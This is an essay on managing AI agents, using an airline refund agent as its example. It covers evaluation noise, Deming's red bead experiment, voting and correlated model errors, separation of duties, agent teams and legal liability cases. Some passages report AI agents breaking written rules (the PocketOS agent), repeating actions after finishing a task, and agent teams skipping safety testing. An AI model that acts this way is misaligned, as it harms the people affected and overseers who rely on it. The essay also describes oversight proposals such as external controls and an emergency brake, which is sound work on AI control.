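The airline can test an agent on far more letters than it could give a clerk on probation, but it should run each candidate agent several times on every letter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs in which agents using three models tried to repair software. An agent's score on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If a new agent beats the old one by two or three points on a single run, it may have done so by chance.

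Probation is also only useful if the worker who passes it is the one who stays, and a new version of a model may behave differently from the last. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports a test in which the company, which evaluates AI models, gave the same 711 office workflows to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The newer model's variants had done better on most public tests of agents, but on Toloka's workflows they scored lower than GPT-5.5 in every matched configuration. They more often found the right information and then kept acting, creating duplicate records or entering a value again. An agent that does this might refund a passenger twice. This is one company's private test, but it is reason enough to give every new version its own probation, even if the previous version did well.

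Dismissal works on people partly as a threat, which has no effect on an agent. The airline can still replace the model, and more easily than it could replace staff, because no notice or severance pay is due. But a new model removes only the faults that came from the old one. If a badly worded policy page caused the wrong refusals, the next model will read the same page and may repeat them.

### Sample inspection and the red beads

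The quality expert W. Edwards Deming had a demonstration for managers who blame workers too quickly. He filled a box with 3,200 white beads and 800 red ones, and asked six volunteers to scoop out 50 at a time with a paddle that had 50 hollows. Red beads counted as defects. Deming played the manager and blamed the volunteers for their red beads, although they had no control over what they drew. Martin, a retired accounting professor, reproduces the counts from a seminar in February 1985:

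| Worker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 14 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 43 |
| Pat | 17 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 35 |
| Bob | 11 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 31 |
| Steve | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 31 |
| Horst | 12 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 43 |
| Dave | 9 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 37 |

A manager who knew only these figures might promote Bob and Steve and warn Dick and Horst. If he had shouted at Pat after the first day, he would have concluded from the second day's figures that shouting works.

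Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, teaches the same lesson to business students with red sweets and a control chart, which marks how far results should stray by chance. The average draw had 9.17 red beads, or 18.3% of 50. The usual limits lie three standard deviations either side of the average:

9.17 ± 3√(9.17 × (1 − 0.183)) = 9.17 ± 8.2

That gives a range from about 1 to 17.4. All 24 draws fall inside it, even Pat's 17, so the chart gives no reason to think any worker was better or worse than the others.

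The airline can use the same chart for its agent. Suppose a clerk rereads 50 randomly chosen refund decisions each week and finds four errors on average. The upper limit is 4 + 3√(4 × 0.92), or about 9.8. A week with seven errors needs no special explanation, but after a week with ten, an engineer should look for a cause such as a changed web page or a new model version. The chart doesn't show whether four errors a week is acceptable. If it isn't, somebody has to change the instructions, the tools or the model, just as only Deming could have taken red beads out of the box.

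Deming also warned against correcting a process after every result. In another of his demonstrations, someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target and moves the funnel after each drop to offset the miss. If a marble lands two centimetres to the right, the funnel moves two centimetres to the left. Suppose the funnel starts directly over the target and each drop has an independent random error. From the second drop on, each marble misses by its own error minus the previous one, so the variance of the misses is double what it would be if the funnel had stayed still. An engineer who adds "be generous" to the prompt after a wrong refusal and "be strict" after a wrong approval may be doing the same thing. He should first run the letter several times to see whether the mistake repeats.

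Olsen describes a worse rule, which is to aim each marble at the spot where the last one landed. The marbles then drift further and further from the target. An agent that saved its decisions as precedents and always followed the latest one could drift in a similar way.

It is hard to say how much of a worker's performance comes from the system. Martin reports that Deming attributed 94% of variation to the system, and Hunter's *Lessons From the Red Bead Experiment with Dr. Deming* quotes him as saying the share may be 98%. These are one man's estimates, and a careless clerk can surely do more damage than a careless bead-scooper. The lesson that most variation comes from the system fits agents better than people, because two copies of an agent with the same model, settings and tools are interchangeable, so ranking them by the complaints they receive would be pointless.

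Small changes in equipment can matter too. Deming used four paddles over some fifty years, and their long-run averages ranged from 9.2 to 11.3 red beads. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises a comparable result from Anthropic, which ran the same set of coding tasks with six different allocations of server resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest allocations, a difference that someone who saw only the scores might have attributed to the model.

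Sample inspection therefore measures an agent's errors, but it doesn't encourage care in unchecked files as it does with staff. It also depends on the inspector. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that a supervisor must track a large and varied stream of information while an agent works, and argues that human oversight means little unless the person can see independently what is happening. At the airline, the clerk should read the passenger's letter and certificate, not the agent's summary of them. If the Wiles experiment is right, not calling the agent a colleague may also help.

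### Second opinions

When a clerk is unsure, she asks a colleague. The airline could run its agent three times on each letter and follow the majority. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose an agent runs a task three times independently and the majority answer is used. If each run is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.512 + 0.384), so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. If each run is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288), which is worse than a single run. More votes widen the difference, and with eleven runs the majority is right 98.8% of the time in the first case and 24.7% in the second. Voting removes variance, but it favours the answer the agent already tends to give, even when that answer is wrong.

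An agent may be usually right on some letters and usually wrong on others. Suppose it is right in 95% of runs on three-quarters of the letters and in 35% of runs on the rest, perhaps those with foreign certificates. Its overall success rate is still 80%, but a majority vote of three runs raises that to only 81.5%. Voting improves accuracy on the easy letters from 95% to 99.3% but lowers it on the difficult ones from 35% to 28.2%. Passengers with foreign certificates would be worse off, and the higher overall rate would not show it.

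In that example, the runs are independent on any one letter, but across all letters their errors tend to fall on the same cases. Statisticians measure this with a correlation r, which is 0 if errors coincide only by chance and 1 if they always coincide. If n opinions each have variance σ² and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With m independent opinions, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

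m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because at that correlation even a thousand opinions are worth less than two independent ones.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the value of asking several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Their errors were more likely to match when the same company had made both models, and also when both models were more accurate, even if different companies had made them.

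Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers in cases where people had already settled which was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above the three were worth 1.41 independent judges. They were right 92% of the time on average. Three independent judges with that accuracy would give a correct majority about 98% of the time, but these three did so only 93.3% of the time. On a harder set of questions about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

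*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Paying for each vendor's higher tier did not remove these errors.

Mixing strong and weak models made errors less alike. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, and the eleven were equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, compared with 1.88 for the six alone. But greater independence did not always make the majority more accurate. On the easier questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, while on the safety questions it did better (71.3% against 68%). The formula measures how much evidence a panel provides, not how often its majority will be right, so Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing a voting method on a small set of examples with trusted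 answers. The airline has such a set if it keeps the letters its clerks have checked.

Correlated errors weaken appeals as well. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interview anywhere (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But a passenger who appeals one model's decision to another model shouldn't expect an independent judgment.

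Second opinions are more useful for flagging doubtful cases than for voting on the answer. Suppose the airline acts only when three runs agree and sends every other letter to a clerk. If each run has an 80% chance of being right (p = 0.8), all three are wrong on 0.8% of letters, and the clerk reads 48%. At p = 0.4, the clerk reads 72%, and wrong decisions fall from 60% with a single run to about 22%, whereas voting would raise them to 65%. Letters on which the agent is nearly always right would seldom reach the clerk. This check misses cases where the agent has misread a rule and gives the same wrong answer every time, so the airline still needs its random inspections.

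### Separation of duties

The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after one of its traders, Nick Leeson, hid enormous losses. Spinellis recalls that Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that was supposed to record and settle the trades. Separating such duties protects an organisation because a fraud then needs two dishonest people, and a second person may notice an honest mistake.

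Restricting an agent's access prevents certain actions whatever the agent's character. If the agent that decides refunds can't access the payment system or the logs, it can't send money to get out of trouble or erase the record, so this half of the method works fully on agents. A second agent has a harder time spotting honest mistakes. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, each overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers they had in common. It especially overrated models from its own company. The airline should have code or a person check the agent's work where possible. Otherwise, it should use a model from another company, but it shouldn't expect too much of it.

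In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed treating every advanced model as an insider risk. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake, and an attacker can take control of it, whereas Sokol's is that a model may be malicious. Companies already manage powerful employees by establishing who they are, limiting their access and recording what they do, and Nadella wants these controls to sit outside the model. He also argues that no model should check its own work and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

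### Incentives

Ouchi studied a company where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year, while the warehouse that stored them needed 1,400 people. The purchasing department could be so small because competing suppliers told it the fair price of each item, whereas the warehouse had about 150 managers watching people work. Markets are a cheap form of control, but they rely on everyone wanting to be paid, so a bonus for accurate refunds would not make an agent more accurate.

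Market rules can still help to choose between agents. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents have no fixed roles and a kind of market determines which of them contributes at each stage of a task. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the design, such as the auction. The rules work by selecting agents, so the agents don't need to be motivated. Such a market works only as well as the signal used to determine which agents are rewarded. Refund decisions don't supply that signal, so the airline can reserve incentives for its human staff.

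### Agents in teams

Researchers have begun to test ideas from management by organising agents in different ways. Lattimer and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard problems in research mathematics. Agents working independently solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. Agents, like committees, tend to settle on one line of reasoning, so the phased system had them explore alternatives before a team checked each promising answer.

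These results are 8, 13 and 18 problems out of 23. The rise from 13 to 18 could be partly luck, but the rise from 8 to 18 is harder to dismiss as luck. The best structure depended on the task, however. In another test, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams, and each arrangement did better on some tasks. The better choice gained up to 13 points.

Teams also use more computing power than a single agent, which can explain part of their success. *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) and *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) both describe agents that organise their own work. Zou's teams averaged 66.7% on five tests of mathematics and physics, while their strongest member scored 48.8% alone. That member reached 58.7% when given as much computing power as the whole team, so organisation accounts for a little under half of the gain. Across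 eight tests, teams gained most where they could recognise correct reasoning once a member produced it. This is much easier for mathematicians than for an airline judging hardship.

Teams can also make worse choices than their members would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine (one project manager and eight coders) on the same jobs. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else was discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal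 to favour.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

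The researchers had a model read the records to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it would miss dying patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Each coder kept to its own part. Psychologists who study bystanders call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis, the differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix problems accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, but much less on the news job.

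Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis job. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The written requirements alone made the coders' choices somewhat more cautious but did not make them test more.

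Naming a safety lead worked even though these agents, unlike a safety lead in a hospital or factory, had no reputation to protect. It apparently worked because it told an agent to look at the whole system and allowed it to make changes. This is perhaps the clearest case of a management method that works on agents without the motive behind it in people.

All five models were from Anthropic, and the jobs forced a choice between safety and cost. A program that catches more sepsis will usually treat more healthy patients too, so the team's choice was worse only if the single agent's choice is the right standard, as Srinivasan and colleagues assume. That assumption seems reasonable when patients are dying.

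Mollick, who teaches managers, used to think that people would have to design organisations of agents as carefully as they design companies. He now says he was wrong, because AI can learn to organise work as it has learned other things. That may well be true of mathematics and software. But the airline doesn't need an organisation of agents for three hospital cases a day, and using a single agent means that no tasks get missed between agents.

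## Who is responsible when an agent acts unexpectedly

However the airline manages its refund agent, some wrong refusals will get through, and a refused passenger may go to court. She can't sue the agent, which owns nothing and has no legal standing. The court has to decide which person or company is responsible for the refusal, and whether the airline can defend itself by saying nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

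### Employees, tools and legal agents

If a clerk carelessly harms a passenger while doing her job, the airline has to pay, even if it chose and trained her well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it can apply even when the employer forbade the act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus, although his employer had given him printed instructions not to. The company still had to pay for the damage, because he was doing its work, however badly. An employer usually escapes liability only if the employee was pursuing business of his own. If the PocketOS agent had been an employee, the written rules it broke would therefore have been a poor defence for its employer.

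Vicarious liability requires an employee who has done something wrong, and a program can't be careless in the legal sense because it owes nobody a duty. When a tool causes harm, the injured person generally has to show that its owner was careless in choosing, testing or using it, or find another ground for a claim.

The word "agent" is misleading here. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts. The agent owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay if she exceeds her authority. A program can't agree to anything, owe loyalty or pay. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

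Calling the refund agent a tool could leave a passenger worse off. Suppose the airline tested it thoroughly and it still gave her bad advice. If a careless clerk had given the same advice, the airline would have to pay, but with a program she might have to prove that the airline itself was careless. A contract removes most of this difference. If the terms of her ticket entitle passengers in hospital to a refund, the airline owes her the money whether a clerk or a program refused it.

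### Looking for the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what knowledge to attribute to two trading programs. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. The program based its prices on other orders on the exchange, and Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders.

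In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which normally kept the exchange supplied with orders. As orders ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

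Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. But nobody on either side knew about these trades until they were over. Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face, which the trial judge and the appeal judges rejected as artificial. The trial judge, at the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), compared the programs to a kitchen blender. A cook knows what she wants from a blender when she switches it on, but the person who starts a trading program does not choose its trades. The judge therefore considered what the programmer knew.

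The appeal judges agreed, and added that anything learned between the programming and the trade counts too. Otherwise, somebody who discovered a fault and kept the program running to profit from it could rely on the programmer's innocence. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2, so the contracts stood. In any case, the judges thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. A case note by the Asia Law Network puts the onus on Quoine's programmer to block trades at unprecedented rates, using a safeguard similar to a payment limit.

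The judges stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning both that they were repeatable and that they did just what somebody had programmed them to do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singapore rules, also joins these two ideas. Both were true of Boonen's program, so the court could start from the price and ask him why he had picked it.

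If the refund agent's language model ran on a repeatable server such as Vosti, it would give the same letter the same refusal every time, but no programmer would have chosen that refusal or be able to explain it. Making an agent deterministic would therefore not be enough for the reasoning in *Quoine* to apply.

The trial judge declined to say how the law should treat a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own". The appeal judges thought existing law was adequate for algorithmic trading and left any fundamental redesign to legislators. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and let Quoine reverse them. His test doesn't depend on how the program reached its price, so a court could apply it unchanged to a language model.

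### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada lost a case much like the refund example. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule, and the airline refused to pay.

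In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. This would have been a strange defence even for a human employee, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

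The tribunal treated the chatbot as a tool, and would probably have reached the same result if a clerk had given the wrong answer. It held Air Canada liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. An operator that had run its agent a thousand times in testing and had a clerk check its answers would have a stronger defence. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision is also a small-claims ruling, which other courts need not follow.

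### Software that takes part in the decision

The software's supplier may also be held responsible. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, and alleges that it discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent under the discrimination laws. Because the alleged agent is a company, the case does not raise the question of whether a program can consent to act as one.

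The ruling rests on the delegation of employers' work to an agent. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the judge drew on a 1984 decision that an employer's agent can be liable when it performs functions that employers traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting applicants is one such function. For the purpose of letting the case proceed, she accepted that Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way" and took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The law firm Seyfarth reports that she contrasted the software with a spreadsheet or an email tool. Workforce Bulletin quotes her warning that an artificial distinction between software and human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws".

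The evidence included a rejection that Mobley received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. As Seyfarth points out, a simple filter for minimum qualifications could have rejected him just as quickly. The speed suggests that a machine was involved but doesn't show what role it played.

Determinism also doesn't settle whether a program takes part in a decision or applies a rule by rote. A model that gives an applicant the same score every time can still take part in the decision, while a filter that rejects everybody without a driving licence only applies a rule. The airline's rebuilt refund system would fall somewhere between the two, since code applies the fare rules but a model reads the certificate. A supplier that confines its software to the customer's rules may reduce its own liability, but the customer is then responsible for those rules.

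More than two years later, no court has decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let applicants pursue age discrimination claims together. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect applicants from practices that unintentionally harm older people more than younger ones. The judge ruled against Workday, and in July she denied its request for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

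On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse permission for wider group claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these applicants. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday also argues that a court would have to judge job by job whether it acted as an agent, because each employer configures the software and recruiters choose whom to reject. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

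### Rules for programs that act on their own

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. For example, an airline sued over its agent's actions could argue that no reasonable airline would have expected them.

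The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted the Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a set of contract rules that countries may adopt in their own law. The Model Law covers systems that can act without a person's review, so it applies whether or not their outputs vary. The parties to a contract can agree on who a system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

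The Model Law also has a rule for surprises. The other party may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the person to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Suppose the airline's agent sells a $900 ticket for $1. The buyer should realise that the price is a mistake, so the airline may be able to refuse to honour the sale. If the agent instead promises a refund to a passenger who was in hospital, she has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the airline is bound by the promise.

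An airline that has accepted variation may also fail the first condition. If one in a thousand test runs produced a $1 ticket, the airline can hardly say that it could not have expected another.

### What bank supervisors ask

Banks have long had to show their supervisors that they control the risk of relying on a faulty model. But the model risk guidance that US federal banking agencies issued in April 2026, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and agents, so banks have to manage these under their general risk practices. Mike Hsu, a former head of the agency that supervises US national banks, and his co-authors say this gives banks more flexibility but leaves them without clear expectations (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*). They note that Singapore's monetary authority is more prescriptive about controls on a running agent.

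Their draft, circulated in September 2026, proposes a standard profile for each agent a bank uses. Unlike the older rules for reactors and aircraft, it does not ask for determinism. The bank states what the agent may do, under which conditions, and tests that claim. Its scope is written

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

and although the proposal is for finance, the refund system shows what the letters mean:

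| Part of the claim | Meaning | Refund system |
|---|---|---|
| T | How much the agent does alone | Decides clear cases, passes unclear ones to a clerk |
| O | Where it is meant to work | Refunds for passengers who missed flights through illness |
| A⁺ | Permitted actions | Read bookings, write to passengers, pay refunds |
| A⁻ | Prohibited actions | Change access rights, create other agents |
| C | Controls around it | $500 a refund, $5,000 a day, full logs |

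Because models are non-deterministic, Hsu and colleagues want repeated runs, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. Before testing starts, the bank sets minimum results, called floors. An agent that misses a critical floor gets no profile, however good its average, and the bank reports each measure separately so that a high score on one can't hide a low score on another. Hsu and colleagues leave the number of runs and the floors to the test plan. To be 95% sure that an agent would break a rule in fewer than one run in a hundred, for example, a bank would need 299 runs without a breach.

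The profile also records who produced the evidence. Level 1 means that the bank has only described the agent, level 2 that it has tested the agent itself, and level 3 that a qualified outsider has done so. The overall level is the lowest of the levels for autonomy, setting, actions and controls:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

If an outsider has tested the payment limits but nobody has tested how well clerks handle unclear cases, the agent stays at level 1.

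If the logs show staff approving everything by reflex, the profile must also classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The bank can test reviewers by planting harmless wrong proposals and counting how many they catch. A named owner signs the profile, and a change of model that could affect tested behaviour normally voids it. The signature would make it harder for managers to pass responsibility to the software, as some did in the Wiles experiment. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* similarly reports advice to give each agent a named human manager.

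Hsu and colleagues have proposed using a profile as evidence, though no regulator has yet required one. A good profile would help a bank show that it had taken care, but a bad one would be evidence that the bank knew about the agent's problems.

### Does accepting variation excuse the operator?

The argument that nobody is to blame for an agent's harmful output depends on describing the harm very narrowly. An operator might make this argument in steps that each sound reasonable: agents vary, everybody knows it, and nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular output.

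The airline can't predict which passenger its agent will wrongly refuse, but it can be almost certain that there will be one. If every case were like the example letter, there would be a wrong refusal on about half of all days. The airline could prevent most of the harm by having a clerk read each refusal, without predicting any single run. In considering mistakes in contracts, the appeal judges in *Quoine* similarly asked only whether a programmer had foreseen the type of mistake, not the particular instance.

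How much prevention the law requires is a separate matter. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose rereading a file costs the airline $5 and a wrong refusal costs the passenger $400. With wrong refusals in one case out of five, the expected loss is $80 a case, so failing to reread is careless. If they happen in one case out of a thousand, it is 40 cents, and the formula would not require a clerk to reread every file. The airline might still need a cheaper precaution, such as an easy appeal.

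So known variation can help an operator if it has measured the variation, found it small and taken the precautions that were worth their cost. The operator's defence is then that it took care, which variation alone does not prove.

The opposing view is strongest for failures of a kind nobody has seen. Imagine that the agent decides 10,000 letters correctly and then sends a refund to the hospital instead of the passenger. The airline could not have learned from its tests that this would happen. A court might call the error foreseeable if it described the harm as a payment to the wrong person, which any payment system can make, but might not if it described the harm as this specific, odd confusion. It would also seem unfair to blame the engineer who ran the tests.

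A company can pay for a loss without accepting blame, though. An employer pays for a driver's carelessness even when it had every reason to trust him, partly because it chose to send him out, profits from his work and can insure against his mistakes. The airline is in the same position with its agent, while the passenger chose none of this. Anyone who compares agents to staff should therefore expect the operator to be responsible for more, since employers have never escaped liability by pointing out that people vary. The airline could reasonably reply that the model's provider is better placed to reduce errors. That is an argument for dividing the cost between the two companies, by contract or in court, not for leaving it with the passenger.

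If knowledge counts against operators, an airline that never tests its agent can say that it never knew. Courts can partly prevent this by asking what a reasonable operator would have found out. It is harder to get evidence of what an operator did know. Law360 reports that the judge in the Workday case ruled in 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias-testing data, so the applicants cannot see the results.

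### Two identical letters, two decisions

Suppose two passengers send an airline the same letter, and its AI agent pays one and refuses the other. Whether the difference is wrong in itself depends partly on what the airline owes them.

If a hospital certificate entitles both passengers to a refund, the refused passenger has a valid complaint regardless of how the other was treated, because the airline owed her money and didn't pay. The other passenger's refund is useful evidence, but the airline would also have wronged both passengers if it had refused them both.

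The comparison matters more when staff "may" refund a ticket in cases of hardship. Neither passenger had a right to the money, so her complaint can only be that the airline treated her differently for no reason. The levelling-down objection is that the airline could satisfy this complaint by refusing everybody, which would help no one. This shows that equality isn't the only thing that matters, but it doesn't justify treating her differently. A clerk who refused her could at least be asked why, and a supervisor could judge the answer. If the random draw made the difference, no reason exists, and any explanation the agent writes afterwards will be false.

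People accept chance in some decisions. When 100 equally qualified applicants want ten interviews, a lottery gives each the same chance and may be fairer than an arbitrary tie-break. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, ranking applicants at random left far fewer of them without an interview anywhere than ranking them with language models did. But a fair lottery is openly random and distributes something that not everybody can have. The refund agent's decision looks like a judgement on the merits even though it depends on chance, and the airline can afford to pay both passengers.

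Discrimination law forbids treating people differently because of traits such as race, sex or age, and in some places it also forbids unjustified practices that fall more heavily on one group. An agent that consistently refused every passenger over 70 would discriminate, but one that wrongly refused 20% of passengers at random would be arbitrary without discriminating in this sense. Private companies are otherwise fairly free to treat customers unequally, but public bodies in many countries must give reasons and avoid arbitrary decisions, so a tax office would find hidden randomness harder to defend than an airline would.

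Random variation can also hide discrimination. A passenger who suspects that the agent refused her because of her name has only one decision to go on, and it might have been bad luck. A tester would need about 1,100 runs with each of two names to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 25%. At fifty cents a run, this test would cost the airline about $1,100, but the passenger has no access to the agent's settings and could not realistically send 2,200 letters.
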